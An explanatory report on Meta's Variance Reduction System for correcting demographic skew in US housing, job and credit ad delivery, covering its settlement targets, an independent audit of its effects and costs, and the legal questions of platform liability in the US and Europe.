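In January 2023, Meta began adjusting the delivery of housing ads in the United States so that the people who saw an ad better matched the people eligible to see it. By Meta's figures, the two groups are now close in sex and estimated race for the large majority of these ads. An independent test found that the system reduces racial skew, but that each ad reaches fewer people and costs more per person. The correction was much weaker when the researchers gave one of their ads a job label.

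### What Meta agreed to

The 2019 limits on targeting did not apply to delivery. Meta acknowledges in its white paper that outside researchers began raising concerns about delivery around that time. After the US housing department investigated, the Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination. The two sides had already agreed to settle, and a federal court in New York approved the terms on June 27. Meta denied wrongdoing.

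According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, a summary of the case, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the act allowed at the time. The changes to its ad system mattered far more. For housing ads, Meta agreed to:

- build a system to reduce differences by sex and estimated race between the eligible and actual audiences
- stop using Special Ad Audiences by the end of 2022
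- give the Justice Department 30 days to object before adding a new targeting option
- keep active ads in a public library that anyone can search
- report its results every four months to an outside reviewer.

In January 2023, the Justice Department announced numerical targets for the new system, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), and said that a court would oversee Meta's compliance until June 27, 2026. Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse, and the department consented to the choice.

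The settlement and its court-backed targets cover only US housing ads. Meta chose to extend the VRS to US job and credit ads in October 2023, and Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) said that housing and job ads in Canada would follow that month.

### How the VRS measures skew

Suppose the warehouse near Columbus runs its job ad with the VRS. Meta first calculates the *eligible ratio* for each sex, which is that sex's share of all the ads, from any advertiser, shown in the past 30 days to people who fit the ad's targeting. If men and women each saw 500,000, the eligible ratio is 0.5 for both. Counting past impressions gives more weight to people who use Facebook often, because Meta has more chances to show them an ad.

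The *delivery ratio* is each group's share of the impressions for the warehouse's own ad. If men have received 400 and women 600, the ratios are 0.4 and 0.6. Meta then calculates what it calls the *variance*:

> variance = ½ × sum over all groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Here the variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%. This means that moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men would make the two sets of ratios equal. (Statisticians use the word "variance" for something else.)

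The eligible ratio counts ads of every kind, so it doesn't fall when showing ads to women becomes too expensive for the warehouse. When the shop outbids the warehouse to show a woman an ad, the shop's ad still counts toward the total for women. The VRS is therefore meant to correct skew caused by rivals' bids as well as by Meta's predictions.

But the VRS takes the advertiser's own choices as given. If the warehouse uploads a list that is 85% male, the eligible ratio will be about 0.85 for men, and the VRS will steer delivery toward that ratio.

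Meta takes a user's sex from their profile. It estimates race from surname and zip code with BISG and sorts people into four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other. It also adds random noise to the counts to make it harder to work out an individual's estimated race.

### How the VRS changes the auction

The VRS acts by changing bids. In the notation of Timmaraju and colleagues, the Meta team that built it:

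> total bid = advertiser bid × VRS multiplier + quality bid

In the earlier example, the warehouse's ad was worth $0.18 for one woman and lost to a rival ad worth $0.19. A multiplier of 1.06 would raise the $0.18 to about $0.191, and the warehouse's ad would win.

For each auction, a machine learning model decides whether to change the bid. The model receives a numerical summary of the viewer's activity and, for each demographic group, a signal showing whether the ad has so far reached too many or too few members of that group. It does not receive the viewer's sex or race.

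Meta trained the VRS model on simulated auctions. After each batch of impressions, the model's score rose for every impression that reached an underserved group and fell for every one that reached an overserved group. The model received only the batch total, so training pushed it to find patterns of activity that went with higher scores. In effect, it learned which viewers probably belong to which group without receiving any individual's label. The VRS thus reduces skew by using the same kind of proxies that let Special Ad Audiences reproduce it.

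Meta uses fixed multipliers based on past auctions. The upward multiplier moves an ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time, and the downward multiplier moves it to the bottom about 85% of the time.

The VRS uses one model for sex and another for race, and it raises the bid only if both models indicate a raise. Suppose an ad has reached too few women and too few Black people. The VRS will raise the bid for a viewer who is probably a Black woman, but not for a Black man or a white woman. The version of the VRS that can also lower bids will lower them for everyone else. If half the eligible people are women and half of each sex are Black, the bid rises for about a quarter of them and falls for the rest, which could make it considerably harder to spend the ad's budget cheaply.

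Meta tested the system for two weeks on real housing ads. When the VRS could only raise bids, the share of ads with a variance above 10% fell by 54% for sex and 30% for race. When it could also lower them, the share fell by 76% and 54%. These reductions were smaller than in simulations, which had predicted 92% and 68% for the second version. The paper does not report what happened to advertisers' costs.

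### Did Meta meet its targets?

The targets are for *coverage*, the share of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit. They rose in stages until the end of 2023 and then stayed the same. The table covers ads with more than 1,000 impressions and combines data from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports (2023 and 2024).

| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
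|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target in both periods. It also beat a separate set of slightly lower targets that covers all housing ads with at least 300 impressions.

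The table doesn't show how many ads would have been within the limits without the VRS, but Meta's two-week test allows a rough guess. In mid-2024, 16% of housing ads with at least 300 impressions had a racial variance above 10%. If the VRS was still reducing that share by 30% to 54%, then between 23% and 35% of ads would have exceeded the limit without it. For sex, the same calculation gives 14% to 27%. So most housing ads may never have been very skewed by this measure, and the striking results in some audits may come from unusually skewed ads.

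Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta supplied, so the match does not confirm the totals themselves. Guidehouse also checked Meta's procedures on a made-up dataset of 10 million users and 10,000 ads. This check could reveal errors in the calculations but not in the count of who saw the real ads. Imana and colleagues, who carried out the independent test in 2025, point out that Guidehouse runs no test ads and receives no information about costs.

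The noise that Meta adds for privacy probably makes its results look worse. In Guidehouse's first set of invented data, the noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut the share of ads with a variance within 5% from 54% to 33%. It also makes the figure for a single ad unreliable. When Meta processed the same data 30 times, the variance of one ad ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%.

Errors in estimated race could have the opposite effect, because an ad that is within 10% by estimated race may be further off by actual race. When Guidehouse raised the cut-off for assigning people to a group from 50% to 60%, coverage changed by only about two percentage points. But both versions rely on the same surnames and zip codes. A better check would use self-reported race, as the independent test did.

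### An independent test

An advertiser can't switch the VRS off, and hiding the fact that an ad is for housing breaks Meta's rules. Imana and colleagues therefore took their six ads, for things such as insurance and golf, and ran a second copy of each under a housing label, which turned the VRS on.

They ran each pair on three audiences to measure race and three to measure sex, for 36 pairs in all. The two copies in a pair went to separate lists of voters so they would not bid against each other.

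The VRS reduced the racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race, and to below 5% in 15 of them. The test provides much less evidence about sex, where there was little skew to correct.

The researchers estimated the eligible ratio from the ads that ran with the VRS, so those ads were bound to look fairly close to it. But they also checked how many people from each group Meta had matched to accounts. By this count, the eligible audience was 43% Black, almost the same as the 42% average for ads with the VRS. Matching happens before delivery, so this is good evidence that the VRS moves audiences toward the eligible mix. The researchers took race from voter records, so the result also suggests that correcting by estimated race works for reported race, at least in North Carolina.

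According to the corrected version of the paper, the VRS reduced the average number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost per person reached by 12.02%. Most of the 36 pairs of ads changed in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole cost increase. But the VRS may not be the only cause, because the paired ads went to different people and so faced somewhat different competition, and the housing label may change other parts of delivery.

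### Fairer, but for fewer people

Suppose an ad reaches 800 men and 200 women from an evenly split audience. If Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) raises the cost of showing the ad so much that the same budget reaches only 200 men and 200 women, the skew is gone, but no more women have seen the ad. Researchers call this *leveling down*. Ebadolahi notes that Meta could meet its targets this way.

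Imana and colleagues looked for leveling down with an ad for a hair product that they expected to go mainly to Black women. They compared Black users with white users, and men with women. In four of six comparisons, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In a fifth, the ad reached far fewer people in one group without a corresponding increase in the other.

The example above was a single ad, and it was not for a job or a home. Across all the ads, the average loss of reach was about a tenth, far less than for this one. When an ad's audience is very lopsided, the underserved group could still gain a lot from a correction. If an ad had reached 800 men and 200 women, a full correction that lost a tenth of its reach would leave 450 of each, more than doubling the number of women.

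Higher costs could also lead a small employer to advertise less, or stop, because it gets fewer applicants for its money. A test with a fixed budget would not detect this effect. Imana and colleagues cite work by Peysakhovich and colleagues suggesting that fairness rules can discourage advertisers in this way.

### The same ad with a job label

Imana and colleagues also ran the hair ad under job and credit labels, showing it to three audiences under each. Meta says it uses the VRS for all three categories, so the results should have been similar.

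| Label on the ad | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The estimated eligible audience was 42% Black. Judging by the midpoint of each range, the job and credit labels removed about a quarter of the skew, while the housing label removed nearly all of it. Under the job and credit labels, the variance stayed above the 10% limit for most housing ads.

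The researchers conclude that Meta applies looser standards where no court order binds it. That is plausible, but the model may also work less well on the newer categories, or need more impressions to take effect. Meta has not published its targets for job and credit ads, so these explanations are hard to tell apart.

This result matters a great deal for job seekers, but it comes from one ad and covers only race. No published audit appears to have repeated the test of Domino's and Instacart ads since the VRS began to cover job ads. If the VRS works well for jobs, the proportion of women should now be almost the same in both audiences.

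### What the targets allow

The settlement's targets are measured in impressions, so Meta could in principle meet them by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few women. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached instead.

The targets also give an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. Since they allow 19% of ads to exceed the 10% limit for race, Meta could leave its largest campaigns uncorrected.

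To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues looked at nearly 33,000 US political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. They used political ads because Meta publishes their spending and reach. The largest 19% of the ads accounted for 79% of the impressions, so exempting them would leave most impressions uncorrected. Exempting a random 19% of ads would leave only about 19% of impressions uncorrected.

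There is no evidence that Meta does this, and Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence against it. In mid-2024, 85.5% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions were within the limit for race, compared with 83.8% of all ads with at least 300. But these figures don't show how often campaigns with a million impressions were within the limit. Imana and colleagues suggest setting separate targets for ads of different sizes, which would close the gap without changing the VRS.

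The formula can also miss the exclusion of small groups, because it measures differences in percentage points. Suppose Black people make up 8% of an ad's eligible audience and receive none of its impressions. The variance is only 8%, so the ad passes the 10% test. A second test could divide each group's share of impressions by its share of the eligible audience, which here would give zero for Black people.

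The targets do not cover age, although Meta said in *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (2022) that its new method would take age into account.

### Meta's case for the system

Meta's researchers defend the eligible audience as a fair standard because the limits on targeting already stop advertisers from choosing housing or job audiences by sex, and the delivery algorithm cannot influence who is eligible. Advertisers can still target people by place and some interests, so their ads should remain reasonably relevant.

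The researchers also say that the VRS fits either of two common definitions of fairness, depending on the ad's targeting. If the targeting picks out the people who qualify for something, the VRS provides *equal opportunity*, which means that qualified people have the same chance of getting it whatever their group. If the targeting is only a rough guide to who qualifies, the VRS provides *demographic parity*, which means that each group has the same chance regardless of qualifications.

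For most job ads, it is the second. The warehouse targets every adult within 15 miles, many of whom could not or would not do the work. That standard is easy to defend for housing, since nearly everyone needs a home, but harder to defend for a hospital that wants qualified nurses, because most of the men and women it pays to reach can't apply. This could justify a looser limit for some jobs, but outsiders can't judge the limit unless Meta publishes it.

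Privacy is Meta's main reason for adding noise and for keeping users' race from the model. A permanent record of every user's estimated race could be abused, so Meta has good reason to avoid creating one. But Imana and colleagues object that Meta never explains exactly what threat the noise protects against. BISG is a public method, so anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can make the same estimate of their race. Meta also hasn't published how much noise it adds, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell the effects of the noise from a failure to correct the skew.

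Meta's team describes the VRS as the first system of its kind to operate at this scale for more than one protected characteristic. Imana and colleagues criticize the system's design but commend its extension to job and credit ads.

### Splitting the budget

The VRS uses one budget for everyone and changes the bids. A simpler method is to give each group its own budget. Imana and colleagues split $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with those of one $20 campaign under the VRS.

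In the great majority of 36 such comparisons, the split campaigns reached more Black people, more white people, more women and more men for the same money. Advertisers can therefore reach a balanced audience without the extra cost of the VRS.

The study doesn't establish why splitting is cheaper. One likely reason is that splitting lets Meta look for the cheapest impressions within each group, while the VRS raises a bid by a fixed proportion even when a smaller increase would have won.

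Spending the same amount on men and women can still produce unequal audiences. If 1,000 impressions cost $10 for men and $12.50 for women, spending $10 on each group buys 1,000 impressions for men and 800 for women. Moving about $1.11 from the men's budget to the women's would give each group roughly 890 impressions.

An employer can't use this method on Meta, because the rules forbid a job ad that targets only women. Meta would have to do it for the employer. Imana and colleagues think this would take little engineering, because Meta already offers tools that divide an advertiser's budget automatically. But to split a budget by race, Meta would have to assign each user to an estimated racial group and act on that label, which the VRS was designed to avoid. The number of budgets also grows quickly as more traits are included. Two sexes, four racial groups and five age bands would need 40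 budgets, and a small advertiser might have only a few cents a day for each.

### Changing the auction, or who pays

A platform could also build the goal into the auction. According to Imana and colleagues, Celis and colleagues proposed in 2019 that platforms place fairness constraints on ad auctions so that each group gets a balanced share of the exposure. For example, a platform might require women to receive at least 45% of a job ad's impressions, then choose the most valuable set of winners that meets this condition. In 2020, Nasr and Tschantz proposed changing the bids that advertisers submit instead of the auction itself.

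Chawla and Jagadeesan's partly random auction has the advantage of not needing data on anyone's sex or race. But if women cost much more to reach than men, a modest bid would still win fewer impressions among women than among men.

Whichever method a platform uses, someone has to bear the cost of the correction. Imana and colleagues report that, in 2024 simulations by Baumann and colleagues, fairness measures could lead to leveling down unless the platform shared that cost. Leveling down means closing the gap between groups by showing the ad less to the favored group, rather than more to the other. One safeguard is to require that an ad's total impressions do not fall.

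Suppose the correction makes the warehouse's $0.18 ad win over the rival's $0.19 ad. If Meta charged the warehouse $0.18, Meta would give up a cent, or $10 over 1,000 such impressions. If it charged $0.19, the warehouse would pay a cent more than the impression was worth to it. Imana and colleagues favor sharing the cost. This seems fair when Meta's own predictions caused the skew, but less obviously fair when the skew arose because other advertisers offered more.

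Imana and colleagues also suggest letting users turn off relevance ranking for housing, job and credit ads while keeping it for everything else. A woman who wants a lumber job could then stop Meta from ranking lumber job ads lower for her because other women showed little interest in them. Meta would not need to know her sex or race, but the option would help only people who found the setting and used it. It would also leave price differences in place, since shops could still outbid employers to show her ads.

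### Is the VRS still running?

Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly whether the VRS continued after that date. The department's summary of the case dates from January 2025, and the latest reviewer's report it lists is from 2024.

The targeting limits have remained in place since the oversight ended. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded small edits to Meta's help page on Special Ad Categories in September 2026. But the VRS appears in neither that record nor Meta's guide for developers, last updated in May. That the categories still exist therefore doesn't show that Meta still corrects delivery within them.

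Meta may well have kept the system, since it had already built it and extended it to job and credit ads without a court order. The Fair Housing Act also still applies. But housing ads, like job ads, would now have no court-backed targets and no required reviewer, and Meta could weaken the correction without telling anyone.

Outsiders could get a good indication of whether the VRS is still working by running the hair ad again with and without a housing label. Three new pairs at $20 per ad would cost $120. If the gap found in 2025 has disappeared and the labeled ad is as skewed as the unlabeled one, Meta has probably switched the VRS off or greatly weakened it.

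## Who is legally responsible for a skew that no advertiser chose?

No US court appears to have held a platform liable for skewed ad delivery after a trial. Meta settled the federal government's housing case, and other US cases have produced only early rulings. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France have found that Meta's delivery of job ads discriminates by sex, but neither could force the company to change it.

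Suppose 90% of the people Meta shows a warehouse's job ad to are men. The warehouse can say it targeted every adult within 15 miles, and Meta can say it only ranked the ad by relevance. A woman who would have applied but never saw the ad does not know she has a reason to complain about either company.

She may also run out of time, because a worker usually has 180 or 300 days to file a federal complaint about job discrimination. Real Women in Trucking, an organization of female truck drivers, argues in its *Charge of Discrimination* (2022) that its members' filing period should start in October 2022, when it first learned how Facebook delivered job ads. Organizations like this one, not individual job seekers, brought most of the cases below.

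### Housing law reaches more publishers than job law

The Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to publish a housing ad that indicates a preference based on race, sex or another characteristic it protects. The similar ban in Title VII applies mainly to employers, employment agencies and unions. Someone who sues a platform over a job ad under Title VII must therefore first show that the platform is one of these.

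| | Housing | Jobs (race, sex and some other traits) | Jobs (age 40 and over) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main federal law | Fair Housing Act | Title VII | Age Discrimination in Employment Act |
| Who must not publish a discriminatory ad | Anyone | Mainly employers, employment agencies and unions | The same |
| How to justify unequal effects | The practice serves a valid interest that a less discriminatory one would not | The practice is job-related and a business necessity | The practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age |

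Title VII lets an employer prefer one sex in the rare case where the job requires it, such as casting an actress. It never allows this for race, and the Fair Housing Act has no such general exception.

Meta would find some of these defenses much easier to use than others. Its model predicts clicks, and a prediction that men will click more often on a mechanic ad would be hard to call job-related, because it isn't evidence that men make better mechanics. For housing, Meta could more easily argue that showing people relevant ads is a valid interest, but its own VRS is some evidence that a less discriminatory method exists. Age is probably the easiest case for a platform to defend, because a predicted click rate might count as a reasonable factor other than age, and two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims over age.

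The advertising bans are also hard to apply here because they cover ads that "indicate" a preference, and the warehouse's ad does not mention men. Federal agencies have argued that the choice of who receives an ad can also indicate a preference, and Real Women in Trucking cites several examples. In 1977, a court ruled against a real estate company that had advertised in publications read mainly by one racial group without balancing them with others. A housing department rule covers advertisers who choose media or locations in a way that keeps information from part of the market. In 2019, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal regulator for job discrimination, found that employers broke the law by limiting Facebook job ads to men or younger people.

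But in all of these examples the advertiser picked the audience. Saying that a platform indicates a preference when its algorithm picks the audience goes further.

### The government's housing case

In March 2019, the US housing department charged Facebook with violating the Fair Housing Act, treating targeting and delivery as separate violations. It objected that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by sex or by interests such as "Hispanic culture". It also alleged that if Facebook expected certain kinds of people to respond more to an ad, the ad would not reach a diverse audience even when the advertiser wanted one.

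The Justice Department ran tests before it sued in June 2022. In one, researchers placed housing ads that were identical except that they showed either a Black family or a white family. Facebook was generally less likely to show white users the ads with the Black family. In another, they advertised homes in a mostly white town and a mostly Black town to people who lived nearby and were similar in income, age and sex. Facebook disproportionately showed white users the ads for the white town and Black users the ads for the Black town.

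The second test did not measure interest in the two towns, which may have differed between Black and white users. Such a difference would be a weaker excuse for a skew in housing ads than in job ads, because steering people toward neighborhoods where their own race already lives is one of the main things the Fair Housing Act exists to prevent.

The Justice Department alleged that Facebook's algorithms relied in part on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. If true, this would support a claim of disparate treatment. The department also alleged disparate impact, and it argued that an algorithm that picks an ad's viewers is in effect choosing where to advertise, so the Department of Housing and Urban Development's rule on that choice applies.

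Because Meta settled, no judge decided whether the Fair Housing Act covers ad delivery. The settlement bound only Meta, so another platform could still argue that the Act does not cover it.

### Is Facebook an employment agency?

Real Women in Trucking filed its complaint with the EEOC in December 2022. The group collected more than 75 real job ads from Facebook's Ad Library instead of buying test ads. It says all of them were open to adults of every age and gender. The table shows some of its examples.

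| Job advertised | Smaller sex in the audience | Aged 55 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet mechanic, Chicago | Under 1% women | 9% |
| Heating and cooling technician | 3% women | 2% |
| Landscaper | 3% women | 4% |
| Entry-level firefighter | 14% women | 10% |
| Prison nurse | 22% men | 18% |
| Home care aide | 6% men | 1% |
| School administrative assistant | 2% men | 6% |

For comparison, the group looked at the 41 million US users whom Facebook labeled as interested in job hunting. About 55% were women, and over 28% were 55 or older.

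The group argues that targeting can't explain gaps like these. Employers could narrow a job ad only by a few hundred approved interests, and most of those were fairly balanced. Women made up 51% of the users interested in construction, but they were 17% of the people shown one construction ad and 3% of those shown another. Even if an employer had targeted people interested in trucks, 41% of the eligible audience would have been women.

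This argument does not account for uploaded lists, which may already consist mostly of men. The sample is also unusual, because the Ad Library gives a breakdown by age and gender only for ads that Facebook has classed as political or about social issues, so the group could see only the job ads in that class. The group also did not control for qualifications.

The figures for age are harder to explain than those for sex. A lack of interest or training might explain why so few women saw the mechanic ad. But older people were scarce in the audiences for nearly all of the job ads, including ads shown mainly to women, even though people over 54 make up about 23% of the US workforce. The ads are not a random sample, but these results are a good reason for a regulator to ask Facebook for the same breakdown for all its job ads.

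The group also found three ads from September 2022 that excluded older people outright. One, for engineers at Portland's transportation bureau, went only to people aged 25 to 54, and Facebook showed it at least 30,000 times before taking it down. Responsibility is easier to assign in that case because the employer set the age limit and Facebook had promised to block such limits.

The group argues that Facebook is responsible for delivery because it is an employment agency. Title VII defines an employment agency as anyone who regularly undertakes, with or without pay, to find workers for employers or jobs for workers. Facebook had answered this argument in an earlier case by comparing itself to a newspaper that prints classified ads, which is not normally an employment agency.

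The comparison to newspapers may not help Facebook much. In the 1960s, many newspapers sorted job ads into "male" and "female" columns, and in 1972 a federal court in Mississippi held that a newspaper could count as an employment agency if it took an active part in sorting the ads. Real Women in Trucking argues that Facebook is even more active, because it identifies job hunters, picks which of them hear about each job and sends them to the employer's website. The group adds that women in the 1960s could at least read the ads in the men's column.

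A court could still reject the argument, because Facebook sells the same delivery service to the warehouse and the shoe shop, and a company that shows people ads of every kind does not obviously "undertake" to find anyone a job. The group has fallback arguments. Facebook is plainly an employer when it advertises its own vacancies, though this covers few ads, and many states forbid anyone to help an employer discriminate.

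The second fallback depends on the employer having discriminated, which is a problem when the employer targeted everyone. One answer is that an employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending it, because it chose to recruit through Facebook. AlgorithmWatch similarly warned that advertisers could be breaking the law through an audience selection they know nothing about. That would put the legal risk on the party with the least control over who sees the ad. The warehouse's best protection would be to advertise elsewhere as well.

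Meta said at the time that it was reviewing the complaint, according to Claims Journal. The EEOC keeps such complaints confidential, and no outcome appears to be public.

### A different route through local law

In its *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025), the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, D.C., accuses Meta of steering for-profit college ads toward Black users and public college ads toward white users. The complaint avoids the question of employment agencies. Imana and colleagues had found the same pattern in their audit of college ads. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case flying* describes the case as the first over discrimination in Meta's education ads, and one of the few to deal only with delivery.

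The center relies on two local laws. The District's human rights act guarantees equal enjoyment of the services of any "place of public accommodation", which includes online businesses. Its consumer protection act bans unfair and deceptive trade practices. The center argues that a business that breaks the first law in its dealings with consumers also breaks the second. It also argues that Meta misled Black users by saying it chose ads for relevance when it chose them partly by race.

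In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court let both claims proceed in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. She called the allegation that Meta denied Black users equal service "archetypal". Meta had asked her to apply a narrower rule on discriminatory ads, which covers only ads indicating that a business will refuse someone service. She declined because the center objected to how Meta distributed the ads, not to their message.

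If delivering ads is itself a service, it doesn't matter that the warehouse's ad looks neutral. Nobody would have to show that it indicates a preference for men, only that Meta gave women a worse service.

Local law also helped with the problem that victims don't know what they missed. The consumer act lets a public interest group sue on behalf of a class of consumers, so the center did not have to find a particular student who had been harmed. Meta objected that the center had not said how many Black users in the District saw the ads or were harmed as a result. The judge held that this could be addressed later in the case.

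For the disparate impact claim, the judge required only a specific practice and a causal link between it and the disparity. She did not examine what is likely to be Meta's main defense, that relevance justifies the practice. The ruling required Meta to answer the complaint by August 14, 2025, but did not decide whether the center's account was true.

### Does Section 230 protect an algorithm?

Section 230, passed in 1996, prohibits treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provides. It has no exception for civil rights claims, so it can block suits under the Fair Housing Act, Title VII or local law.

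Two federal appeals court decisions from 2008 show roughly when courts protected websites from discrimination suits before delivery algorithms became an issue. One court protected Craigslist from a suit over discriminatory housing ads because users had written them. Another refused to protect Roommates.com, which had required users to state their sex and sexual orientation and used the answers to match them with each other.

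The advertiser writes the ad, but Meta decides who sees it. Meta argues that suing over this decision means treating it as a publisher, and some federal courts have accepted similar arguments. In 2019, an appeals court in New York protected Facebook from claims that its algorithms had recommended content from the militant group Hamas. In 2024, an appeals court in Philadelphia denied TikTok similar protection in a case about videos it had recommended to a child.

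Judge Williams sided with the center. She followed a colleague's earlier ruling and held that Section 230 covers only harm that originates in particular third-party content. Meta could not use that defense merely because it would have no ads to steer if colleges bought none. She noted that neither the US Supreme Court nor the District's highest court had ruled on this part of the test. The California Court of Appeal had also rejected the Section 230 defense in Liapes's insurance case.

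The distinction makes better sense for job ads than for violent or dangerous videos. If a platform recommends a dangerous video, the harm comes largely from the video's content, and deleting it would prevent the harm. But a job ad that Facebook shows mostly to men usually has nothing wrong with its content, and deleting it would only stop men from seeing it too. Meta could answer that audits found the ad's picture to be a major cause of the skew, but the picture has this effect only because Meta's software uses it to choose the audience.

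### What the Dutch and French bodies decided

The European complaints were based on Global Witness's test ads, whose audiences were often almost entirely male or almost entirely female. In 2023, Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organization, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The French group Fondation des Femmes complained in France.

On February 18, 2025, the Dutch institute ruled that showing people job ads is a "service" under Dutch equal treatment law. Judge Williams reached a similar conclusion five months later. The institute accepted that the tests raised a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta had to rebut. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, the institute found that Meta had failed to do so. It also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take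 steps to neutralize it.

The shift in the burden of proof was probably decisive. Global Witness's tests could not rule out other explanations, such as differences in qualifications, but Meta had much of the data needed to check them. A test like this can reasonably raise a presumption of discrimination if the company that holds the records then gets a chance to disprove it.

MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that Meta acknowledged that gender data can be part of its algorithm. The institute, College voor de Rechten van de Mens, did not find direct discrimination, although its guide for employers, *Recruiter of computer?*, classes selection by sex as direct discrimination. One possible explanation is that gender data may not have decided who saw these particular ads. The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination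 matters because European law allows a company to justify indirect discrimination with a good enough reason, while direct discrimination is lawful only in a few specific situations.

The guide also tells employers that they are responsible if an algorithm they use leads to unlawful discrimination. A Dutch employer can't assume that the ruling against Meta frees it from responsibility.

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar decision on October 10, 2025. It found that Meta's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as quoted in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, but classed this as indirect discrimination. According to Reuters, it recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France take measures to make job ads non-discriminatory. It gave them three months, and Meta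 rejected the decision.

The French watchdog issued only recommendations. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Dutch ruling is not legally binding either, although experts said a court would have to consider it if the dispute went further. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer, said the ruling could also lead to fines from the data protection regulator. Meta declined to comment to CNN on the Dutch decision.

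There is no sign that Meta has changed how it delivers job ads in either country. Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview with Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann, mentions no change, although the French deadline had passed nine months earlier. It reports that Meta argued throughout the Dutch case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Bannor also said the institute had found no age discrimination, even though the ads reached some age groups more than others.

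Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness called it "outrageous" that Meta had corrected delivery in the United States but not everywhere. The VRS's method of estimating race would need adapting for Europe, but the Dutch and French complaints are about sex.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to make disparate impact cases a low priority. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close the disparate impact complaints they were still investigating. If Real Women in Trucking's complaint was still open, this would have affected only part of it, because the group also alleges disparate treatment and discriminatory advertising, which the executive order does not cover.

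An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act also covers disparate impact claims. Private plaintiffs can still bring these claims, and a worker can go to court after the EEOC closes their complaint.

Private plaintiffs lose the government's help. Before the government sued, federal investigators had learned what data Facebook's delivery system used. A woman who missed a job ad usually can't demand Meta's records until a judge has let her case proceed, and she needs some evidence of what the algorithm did to get that far. Public audits have therefore become more important to private plaintiffs.

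The retreat also gives plaintiffs more reason to look for disparate treatment. Real Women in Trucking quotes a Facebook help page that listed a user's age and gender among the things Facebook could use to choose ads. That statement is consistent with what Meta acknowledged in the Netherlands. Plaintiffs would still have to show that Meta's model now uses sex for US job ads.

States and cities can enforce their own laws whatever the federal government does, and the Washington case uses one such law. California's rules on automated decisions in employment, in force since October 2025, list directing job ads to targeted groups as an example of what an automated system can do. But state laws differ, and California's Unruh Act, which Liapes and the plaintiffs suing Google rely on, generally covers only intentional discrimination.

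### Should the platform be liable?

The best argument for holding platforms liable is that only they can fix the problem. The warehouse has no direct way to correct the skew. Meta can correct it, and doing so reduces an ad's reach by roughly a tenth, judging by the independent test of the VRS. If the law holds only advertisers responsible, the platform has little legal reason to prevent the skew.

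There are serious arguments against holding platforms liable. Some skew arises because shops bid more to reach women, and it seems harsh to blame Meta for what shops are willing to pay. To correct a racial skew, a platform has to estimate its users' race, which many of them would dislike. And a platform that faces large damages may simply stop selling the ads, as Google and Meta both did with political ads in the EU over rules they disliked. If Meta did the same with job ads, small employers would lose a cheap way to recruit, and women would see no more vacancies than before.

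These arguments work better against requiring identical audiences than against imposing any liability. The Dutch duty of care suggests a middle course, in which a platform must measure the skew in its job ads and take reasonable steps to reduce it. A platform could then show an ad for a nursing job to more women than men without breaking the law, but it would be liable if it never checked for skew. The weakness of this approach is that courts or regulators would have to define "reasonable" in numbers, as the housing settlement did.

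Platforms could also argue that choosing what to show people is speech protected by the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. But the Court left open whether this applies to an algorithm that responds only to user behavior. A system that predicts clicks on job ads looks much more like such an algorithm than like an editor with a point of view.

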